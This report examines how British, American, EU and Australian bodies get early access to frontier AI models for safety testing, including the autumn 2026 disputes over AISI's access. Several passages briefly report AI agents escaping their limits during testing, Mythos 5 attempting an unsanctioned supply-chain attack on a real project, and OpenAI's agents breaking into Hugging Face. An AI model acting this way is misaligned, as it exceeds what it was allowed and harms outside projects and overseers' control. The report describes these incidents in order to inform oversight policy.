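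There is better evidence about rivals that would not wait. The AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models with those of the best closed models. Leading open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If open-weight developers carried on while a closed model was delayed by one month, the delay would use up a quarter of a four-month lead, or a seventh of a seven-month lead.

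Nobody has measured how testing affects the gap between closed and open models. AISI also warned that it could not predict whether open models would soon match the more recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some of the open-weight developers' progress may depend on the release of closed models, for instance if they train on those models' answers. A delay would then slow open-weight developers too, and the closed models' lead would shrink by less.

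The gap between closed and open-weight models matters for safety as well as profits, because users can easily get around an open-weight model's safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the narrower gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. If defenders can use a strong closed model for several months before criminals have an open one, they can find and repair weaknesses first, but each week they wait for access shortens that lead.

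The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried such a defence on its own systems. In a two-week exercise it described in July 2026, staff used several frontier models to look for errors in the settings of a test copy of their research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems. This is direct evidence that the models are useful to defenders, although one exercise cannot show how much damage the repairs prevented or how much worse an older model would have done. The work also required skilled staff who knew the system, so a hospital without such people might gain little from getting the model a month earlier.

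A delay also keeps the model from attackers, who could use it to find weaknesses just as defenders could. Whether attackers or defenders lose more from a month's wait depends on how well the safeguards work and how quickly defenders make repairs. An early launch could help criminals more than hospitals if the safeguards are weak, but the case for it is much better if they are strong and trusted defenders get special access. A developer can also give the model to selected defenders while testing continues, so that only general customers have to wait.

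## How do the United States and other governments arrange testing?

The United States, like Britain, tests unreleased models with the consent of their developers. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has announced agreements with five companies, and since August 2026 the White House has also had a confidential procedure for reviewing models that are unusually good at hacking. The European Union imposes legal duties on developers and can fine those that break them, but developers do not need its approval before a launch.

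### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. CAISI can't order a company to do anything. In August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

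The Trump administration kept the centre but changed its priorities. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. It became the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI, with an emphasis on national security and international competition. CAISI has since renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect these priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*.

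On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is more specific than any published British memorandum. The agreements cover evaluation before a model is publicly available, further tests afterwards, and research. Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none. By 5 May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. The total includes released models, so it does not show how often CAISI tested a model before its release.

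The American agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other parts of government can take part. An American weapons scientist could in principle ask a model real questions about weapons, whereas AISI's testers had to use harmless stand-ins. This would be a substantial advantage for judging biological or nuclear risks if CAISI used it, but the announcement does not establish that it does.

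### A small centre under new management

CAISI has a small budget of about $10 million a year and has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The head of NIST has been filling in.

The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A competent tester can help a developer fix its product and reassure its customers.

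CAISI still publishes guidance. In autumn 2026, it and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that break out of their limits during training or testing. The practices include notifying the government and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. This was useful advice after the summer's escapes, but it doesn't include public information about any particular model.

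By then the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In late September President Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out that the order defines the new term as the technologies that the law already calls AI, so the new name did not by itself change what the centre tests.

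A change in who supervises the centre could matter more. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. An official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

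Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. AISI also moved closer to a head of government when it joined the Cabinet Office, but it has kept publishing results that embarrass developers. CAISI had already stopped doing so before its planned move. If it doesn't publish its findings, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the White House has changed them.

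### The White House review

Anthropic's Mythos prompted the White House to act by showing how good AI had become at hacking. An early draft of an executive order gave the government 90 days with a new model. Many companies wanted less, according to Gold's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (2026). Some industry officials reportedly asked for as little as 14 days (Engadget, *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*). Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, hours before it was due to start, and signed a shorter order on 2 June.

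The order, published as the White House's *PROMOTING ADVANCED ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE INNOVATION AND SECURITY*, gave officials 60 days to set up a review with these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, measures the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. The NSA's director decides whether the model is covered, after consulting other officials.
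3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

The Treasury, the NSA (through the Department of War) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (through the Department of Homeland Security), lead the design of the procedure. The order mentions NIST only as a body to consult. This seems odd, because NIST's own centre, CAISI, has tested commercial models since 2024, although the NSA knows more about hacking. CNA reports that CAISI has some role in the finished procedure.

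Under the order, the government gets a model up to 30 days before the first outside partners do. News reports often described the 30 days as the time before public release, but the government may have the model for longer than that. If a company gives a model to the government on 1 March, to selected banks on 31 March and to the public on 30 April, officials will have had it for 60 days before its public release. Because 30 days is a maximum for the first stage, a company that gave the government its model only two days before the banks would still comply with the order.

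Thirty days include about 21 working days, which should be enough for nearly all the quick and standard tests on AISI's list and a start on the slower work. However, the order doesn't guarantee testers all of that time or specify which version of the model they should get. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but dangerously good at biology would not qualify. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

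Besides measurement, the review is meant to give defenders a head start. The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate how they find software flaws and release fixes. It called on CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A government that wants to use the 30 days to fix flaws has good reason to seek early access to the model, even if its testers finish in a week.

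### Is the review really voluntary?

The executive order directs federal agencies but gives them no power over developers, so a developer that refused to take part would not violate it. The order states that nothing in its section on model access authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates AI.

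But the American government can put pressure on a developer in other ways. Earlier in 2026 it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, NDTV Profit reports, and in September it told Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models until it had cleared them. The Department of War, which the NSA belongs to, had also blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after a disagreement over the limits on its models in classified military systems. A company under such pressure might hesitate to decline an invitation from the NSA.

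Before Trump signed the order, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group in Washington, told Engadget that an administration could use security as a pretext to block or weaken a model it disliked for political reasons. He said a secret procedure would make this possible. No public evidence shows that officials have used the review in this way, but the procedure offers little protection if they try, because outsiders cannot check what standard they applied.

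The administration finished the framework by 3 August and invited companies to the White House the next day to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration did not publish the text. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or admit that one took place. OpenAI chose to disclose that it had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive".

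CDT asked the White House to publish the framework. Semafor's column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* is less concerned about secrecy. It argues that the science of testing is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe, so the government has no tested approval method to hide. In the columnist's view, officials mainly get an early look at what is coming, and they would want to keep some of that secret, especially if it helps with their own hacking.

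This argument is a reasonable defence of keeping test questions and some results secret, but it does little to justify hiding the procedure itself. The government could publish who decides, how long the review lasts and whether a developer can dispute the outcome, because these details would not help anyone attack a power station.

The review may also miss some of the models that worry Britain. It would cover only the best models from American developers and exempt cheaper ones, according to a Politico report cited by Semafor. That would leave out the Chinese open-weight models.

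### An accord with the companies, and a bill to compel them

On 29 September six technology companies signed a separate accord with Trump, promising internal controls and outside checks. At a later meeting, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have a committee of independent board members review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These private audits could add to government tests but do not give any government access to a model. The companies choose and pay the auditors, who may hesitate to give a client bad news.

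A new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, is also reviewing what the government should do. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and TechRadar reports that the group has 120 days to make recommendations.

Two members of Congress, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, want to go much further. On 10 November they introduced the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require the NSA to review a model before its first release and again after any substantial change. The NSA would check whether the model has serious hacking abilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and launch plans.

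A bill would give the NSA 30 days to test a model, with a possible extension of another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before launching, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This answers developers' complaint about open-ended tests better than any existing arrangement, because a missed deadline would not hold up the launch. But if several companies submitted models at once and the NSA ran short of staff, a dangerous model could be released before anyone had finished testing it. The bill has gone to committees and is not law.

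### The partnership between Britain and the United States

The partnership that the British and American governments signed in April 2024 is another non-binding memorandum. It provides for joint tests, shared research, staff exchanges and shared access to models, according to the British AI Safety Institute's one-sentence notice, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*.

Shared access is the most valuable of these for Britain and the hardest to deliver. The models belong to the companies and usually run on their computers, so CAISI can't pass one to AISI as it might a report. The governments can ask a developer to give both teams access, but the developer has to agree.

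The partnership has nonetheless produced evaluations, including joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024 and a later assessment of Kimi K3. But it rests on a memorandum between two testing institutes, which did not stop a more senior office, the White House, from interrupting AISI's access to new models in September 2026.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is a binding law on AI systems and models sold in the EU, including those from American companies. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must assess and reduce the risks of such models, test them against attack, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

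These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents from developers. It can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents don't settle whether a developer has complied or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. For an evaluation, it may ask for access through an API or other technical means, including the source code.

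The European Commission has enforcement powers that AISI lacks. If the AI Office finds a serious problem, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer that refuses, or that denies access for an evaluation, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In practice, the Commission will mostly use this power after release, because the Act does not require developers to submit a model and wait for a decision. The AI Office may well know about a model before launch, since developers must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the training threshold or will do so, but it will not necessarily have tested the model. If the evaluation of an open-weight model starts after launch, it may be too late for a withdrawal to work.

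The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, covers testing before release. Its chapter on safety and security asks developers to finish a full assessment before putting a model on the market. They should appoint qualified independent evaluators as well as testing the model themselves. A developer can skip the independent evaluators if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

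The first exception could prevent a lot of pointless work on minor updates. But the developer would have to judge how similar two models are before an outsider has examined the new one. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview show how much models with the same name can differ.

The code suggests that at least 20 working days is adequate for most risks and methods, including time to design the tests and analyze the results. This is guidance rather than a fixed minimum, so a developer could justify a shorter test. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign the code, two months before it gave AISI less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Commission could not yet enforce the rules at that time, and AISI was not necessarily doing the work the code asks for. Even so, the case suggests that a written benchmark has little effect until somebody checks whether developers meet it.

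OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI also signed in 2025. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but has to demonstrate its compliance in another way.

Developers that follow the code send the AI Office a detailed report on each model around the time of launch, and publish a summary if one is needed to deal with the risks. The public may therefore learn less than the regulator, as in Britain. Unlike its British counterpart, the AI Office can ask for more information and punish a refusal.

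Britain benefits from this only indirectly. The Act gives AISI no right to see a model or the Commission's findings. But if developers sell much the same model everywhere, a safeguard the Commission forces them to repair should also protect British users.

### Australia and other countries

Britain and Australia signed an agreement in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The AI Security Institute and the Australian AI Safety Institute will exchange information on what frontier models can do, develop good testing practice and share research, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Staff may also move between the two institutes. The announcement does not mention shared access to models, unlike the notice of the American partnership two years earlier.

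Australia could still benefit considerably, because a report from Britain's AISI costs it far less than building its own cyber ranges. But it would depend on AISI getting access to the model and being free to share its findings.

AISI also shares methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of research bodies from several large economies. Members have practised testing together on models that were already public, starting with Meta's Llama 3.1 in November 2024. These exercises do not require a developer to trust members with an unreleased model. Japan and Singapore have institutes in the network, but neither institute received Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing in April 2026.

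### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Moment of access | Power over release | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | Voluntary agreements | Often before release, with no published minimum time | None | Some results, but rarely the length of a test |
| US: CAISI | Voluntary agreements | Before and after release | None | Had stopped publishing model reports by August 2026 |
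| US: White House review | Executive order that does not bind developers | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | None under the order | Confidential procedure, no duty to publish results |
| EU: Commission | AI Act | When it opens an evaluation, mostly after release | Can restrict or withdraw a model, backed by fines | No general duty to publish test results |
| EU: independent evaluators | Voluntary code that supports duties under the AI Act | Before release, with two exceptions; at least 20 working days suggested | None | Developer publishes a summary where needed |
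| Australia: agreement with the UK | Voluntary memorandum | No access to models mentioned | None | Institutes share findings with each other |

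## When has the UK been refused access, or given it late?

The best-documented refusal came in September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. According to journalists, three of the four leading developers had not yet let AISI test their unreleased models as of spring 2024. In late September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A 2025 dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was largely about what counts as a release.

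### Three companies out of four

Politico reported in April 2024, citing four unnamed people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta were about to launch new models and had not given AISI access for testing. Anthropic had launched its latest models in March without AISI testing them. Google DeepMind had given AISI some access.

Anthropic and Meta gave different reasons. Jack Clark of Anthropic said that testing before release was hard to arrange and that his company was working on it with AISI. Nick Clegg of Meta said that his company dealt mainly with the American institute. AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June, which supports Clark's account, and tested OpenAI's o1 before release later that year. Clegg's answer was closer to a refusal, and no AISI test of an unreleased Meta model appears to have become public since. Testing before release was more important for Meta's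 models than for most because they were open-weight.

In a report at the end of that parliament, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was "concerned" and that a lack of access, if the reports were true, would undermine AISI's mission, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The committee wanted the government to list the models AISI had tested before release, summarise the results, and say what changes developers had made or declined to make. It also wanted the government to name any company that had refused access and give its reasons. Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether it had tested every model the companies had promised, but got no answer.

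The MPs wrote that a refusal would contravene the "reported agreement" at Bletchley Park. They were right to word this cautiously, because the Bletchley statement had set no deadline. The list the committee asked for would have been more useful than arguing about broken promises, but in January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still would not say which companies' latest models AISI had seen.

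### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model in March 2025 and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments and that AISI was among the external testers of Gemini 2.5.

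Google's reply did not say when AISI tested the model. If AISI had received it weeks after the public did, the reply would still have been true, and Google could have added that an experimental version was not a full release. The Seoul text does not cover when outsiders should get a model. PauseAI has proposed that a model count as deployed once the public can use it, which would remove the ambiguity. AISI did test the model, so at worst Google gave it access late.

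### Autumn 2026, day by day

The events of autumn 2026 are easier to date, but unnamed people are the source for some of the most important ones.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| August | AISI reports the incidents in its July cyber tests and pauses its riskiest ones | AISI |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1, which AISI has not received | AISI's director, citing Anthropic |
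| 3 September | OpenAI starts to release GPT-6 Astra, which AISI has tested | OpenAI and AISI |
| By 9 September | The Financial Times reports that AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 | Unnamed British officials are among its sources |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | The companies |
| By 25 September | Politico reports that the White House asked both companies to hold these models back from AISI | Two unnamed people |
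| 1 October | AISI announces that it can resume most of its testing | AISI |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has restored access | A press report |
| 12 October | Narayan announces that AISI is testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon | Narayan, in a speech |

### Why did AISI not get Mythos 5.1?

Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, with looser safeguards than usual, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI therefore could not buy access after the launch, as it could have with a model on general sale.

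*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Strictly speaking, Anthropic had also bypassed it with its March 2024 models, before the two had worked out how to test together. But the change was abrupt, because the institute had received the original Mythos only five months earlier.

The main on-the-record account comes from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, who wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". If so, Anthropic did not single out AISI, but de Zoete's account does not explain why the company excluded organisations outside the US. Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. The company did not respond to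 ITPro's questions.

British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. But OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release that week, which is evidence against an industry-wide shift. A Cabinet Office spokesperson cited the test in defending AISI's position, telling ITPro that the institute had tested Astra "only last week". Taken literally, this means that AISI was still testing the model in the last days before OpenAI began the release.

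The American government may have influenced Anthropic. In June it had temporarily restricted exports of two earlier Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect stopped foreigners from using them and gave Anthropic a good reason to avoid a repeat. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that a White House order prompted the company to restrict Mythos 5.1. However, he places the order in September, and the White House request that Politico reported concerned models released three weeks after Mythos 5.1.

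An earlier American policy could explain the difference. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finalised its voluntary procedure for testing models' hacking abilities at the start of August. That was four weeks before Anthropic's launch. A senior American official later told Politico that reviewing models before foreign partners saw them had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If that is accurate, the policy may have covered Mythos 5.1 too. It would also have covered Astra, so either the American review of Astra finished early enough for AISI to test it too, or OpenAI did not follow the policy. The first possibility is plausible because OpenAI did submit Astra to the White House review, but nobody has confirmed it.

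AISI's own security problems may also have influenced Anthropic's decision. Mythos 5 caused all but two of the incidents in AISI's July tests. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and did not finish the first phase of its security work until the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A developer might hesitate to give its next model to a tester in those circumstances. But no source has connected the incidents to Anthropic's decision, and OpenAI kept working with AISI even though its own model had caused the other two incidents.

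The pause also meant that Britain lost less in September by not having access to Mythos 5.1, because AISI could not have run its most dangerous cyber tests until the end of the month anyway. With access, it could still have attacked the model's safeguards, tested its knowledge of biology, or run the simulated supply-chain test that it used on Astra. The last would have been especially informative, because the previous Mythos had attempted a supply-chain attack on a real project.

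### What Parliament learned

MPs were already finding it hard to get a meeting with AISI. On 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete in a published letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute and had heard nothing firm until that week. AISI had then offered a date during Parliament's recess for the party conferences. Byrne asked for a reply by 15 September. He wanted the meeting for an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce, and did not mention Mythos.

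Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the Financial Times report at Prime Minister's Questions. Andy Burnham replied that Davey was "absolutely right" about the risks of AI to national security, but that AI could also help keep the country safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In the quoted reply, Burnham did not say whether Britain should have had the model.

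### The White House request

Politico's report two weeks later was potentially more serious, because it involved two companies and an instruction from their own government. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to ITPro's summary. It was meant to let American officials review the new models before the companies shared them with international partners. Politico's two sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

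Accounts differ on how firm the request was. Politico wrote that the White House "asked" the companies to withhold the models, Bloomberg that it "told" them to, and Butcher that it "ordered" them to. The executive order behind the American review gives officials no power to forbid sharing, so "asked" probably describes the legal position best. But "asked" may understate the pressure on the companies, especially on Anthropic after its earlier disputes with the administration.

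The request would have delayed AISI's access to the models until American officials had finished with them. With a fixed launch date, AISI would have only the time left over. The White House procedure allows up to 30 days for the American review. If a company had a model ready 30 days before launch and the review took 25 days, AISI would have five days to test it. If the review took the full 30 days allowed, AISI would get the model on the same day as customers.

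The Indian Express noted that British ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access beyond Mythos 5.1. Neither company replied when ITPro asked about the request, and AISI's spokesperson said only that the institute worked closely with the American government and the companies. The request very probably happened, because two independent news organisations, Politico and Bloomberg, reported it, and one source was an American official who defended it. It is less certain that AISI missed all three models launched on 22 September, since no named official or company has said so.

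AISI could still have examined some of these models after launch. The American testing company Gray Swan (2026), for instance, has since published its own results for Claude Opus 5.5. But an institute testing after launch would have to work with whatever safeguards the developer leaves on, and customers would already have the model by the time it reported its findings.

### The reversal

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher, summarising the story, credits lobbying by Narayan. The September reports had named only Anthropic and OpenAI, so either the restriction was wider than they suggested or the Telegraph was describing AISI's access in general.

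Narayan spoke at Imperial College London the next day. He said the government had been working with Washington and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He mentioned talks at a gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. The word "retain" implies that Britain had not lost access, but Bloomberg described the outcome as the reversal of an American policy.

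Narayan named only one model, Gemini 4 Argon. This is good evidence that AISI was testing a new American model, but weak evidence that the September problem was over, because Google, which makes Argon, was not among the companies the White House had reportedly approached. It also doesn't show that AISI had the model before anyone else outside Google. The Tribune says the tests took place before Google released it "more widely", which suggests that some users already had it.

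Asked how long the new access would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any outcome was, NDTV Profit reported. He said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation. He cited the conversations that had taken place and did not mention a written agreement.

Butcher expects the two governments to clash over regulation, since Burnham wants common international standards and Trump thinks American developers should largely police themselves. If they do, Britain may find it harder to criticise American policy while its testers depend on American goodwill. In the same speech, Narayan promised to support British AI through a Sovereign AI programme and a plan for AI hardware. These could reduce this dependence in the longer term, but neither will give AISI a British frontier model to test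 soon.

### The position in December 2026

If OpenAI ever stopped giving AISI access, it has clearly resumed. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI confirmed that this was a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, so it had four days after the test ended to act on AISI's findings before publishing the card. OpenAI says that it released the model with stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking help than the tested version had, and that anyone who wants broader access must pass an extra security review.

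There is much less evidence about Anthropic. By 25 November, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had published no post on Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Its latest work on an Anthropic model, from 23 October, examined why Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned attack in July. The lack of posts does not prove that AISI never received the two models, because it had also published nothing on Gemini 4 Argon, which Narayan had confirmed it was testing. By 1 December, Gray Swan was publishing results for a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5.2.

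The Zero Energy results suggest the same thing but don't prove it. All three models in AISI's December report came from OpenAI. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds only that the institute expects to test other developers' models in the future. The range was new, and AISI may have started with the models it had available. But Mythos 5.1 would have been an obvious comparison, since an earlier Mythos was the first model to finish The Last Ones, one of AISI's easier ranges.

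As of early December, there is no public evidence that AISI has received Mythos 5.1, or that it has tested any Anthropic model before release since the summer. AISI or Anthropic could confirm or deny both in one sentence, without revealing anything about how the model works.

### What could a British agreement prevent?

An agreement with the developer would help most when the company decides to withhold a model. Anthropic's memorandum has no clause on unreleased models. A better agreement would say which models it covers and require the company to explain in writing why it is holding one back. It would not be legally enforceable, but ministers would at least know whether the reason was a broken promise, a security concern or an instruction from Washington.

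Clark's difficulty in 2024 was practical, and it mostly went away once his company and AISI gained some experience. An agreement can deal with the rest by fixing in advance how many days testers get and which version they receive. It could also settle Google's argument with the parliamentarians by defining release as the first day anyone outside the company can use a model, even as an experiment.

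Neither kind of clause would do much to counter a request from the US government. A developer with its headquarters, staff and much of its business in the United States will usually put a White House request ahead of a voluntary promise to the UK. The UK would need a stronger agreement with the US than their 2024 partnership, which did not prevent the September request.

Joint testing, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, would be the most useful thing to negotiate, because neither institute would have to wait for the other. The US would also benefit, because AISI has much more money than its American counterpart and builds cyber ranges that both could use. American officials might still want some time alone with a model, especially for classified work. They could have it while AISI ran its other tests, if the developer gave both governments access from the start.

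Even an agreement of that kind would last only as long as the White House wanted it to.

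## Should developers be legally required to give access?

A legal duty to give access would help most when a developer sells a model in Britain but gives AISI too little time to test it. It would help much less when a company keeps a model out of the country, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, or when the US government forbids sharing. Labour promised binding rules in 2024, and two parliamentary committees called for them in autumn 2026, but by early December the government had not introduced a bill.

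### The promise of 2024

In February 2024, before Labour took office, Conservative ministers said they would consider binding requirements for developers of the most powerful systems. They thought voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced abilities, Computer Weekly reported. That May, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked what would trigger a decision to legislate, such as a model's test scores or the computing power used to train it. The MPs also feared that AISI would struggle to get unreleased models without the power to compel developers, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*.

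Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). By September, press reports described a bill that would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length public body, which works at some distance from ministers, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024). In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year.

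In January 2025 the government agreed that AI needed its own law and promised to consult on one shortly. It also said it would put AISI on a "statutory footing", meaning that an Act of Parliament would establish it. That would make AISI harder to abolish but would not by itself give it any power over companies. The stated aim was to strengthen AISI's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers, according to the Society for Computers & Law (SCL) notice *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Any power to compel access would have had to come from the binding rules on companies.

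The government never introduced those rules. In February 2025, unnamed Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers were delaying the bill until at least the summer to please the Trump administration (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the science committee, said her committee had asked the science minister whether American criticism of European regulation was the reason. In the LabourList opinion piece, a supporter of the bill blamed "competing priorities" instead, though both explanations may be true.

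Some members of Parliament have introduced their own bills, which rarely become law without the government's support. The latest is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*.

### Narayan's defence of voluntary testing

On 8 July 2026 Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether it was satisfactory that AISI could not demand access to models. Narayan replied that getting access mattered more than the legal means of getting it. He said Britain was the only country outside the United States that could test closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, and credited the skill of AISI's staff. He said he knew of no other country that had obtained such access by law. He argued that anyone who wanted to replace a working system should show that the new one would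 work better, but he was "not at all ruling out" a law at some point. The exchange is in the transcript of a Business and Trade Committee hearing, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

Maynard replied that some of this access was poor. He said AISI could not verify how well the final configuration of GPT-5.5 worked, and had only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was compressed. Narayan denied that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail, but he also called Britain's ability to get models "very tenuous".

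His case rested on AISI's record, but less than two months later Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. The institute still had the expertise that had won it access before, so expertise was evidently not enough. There had been a warning at the same hearing, when Byrne said that the United States had delayed Britain's access to some advanced models in the preceding weeks.

Onwurah wrote to Narayan on 4 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. She asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering legal requirements (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She wanted an answer by 18 September and intended to publish it, but no reply appears to be public.

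### What two committees have proposed

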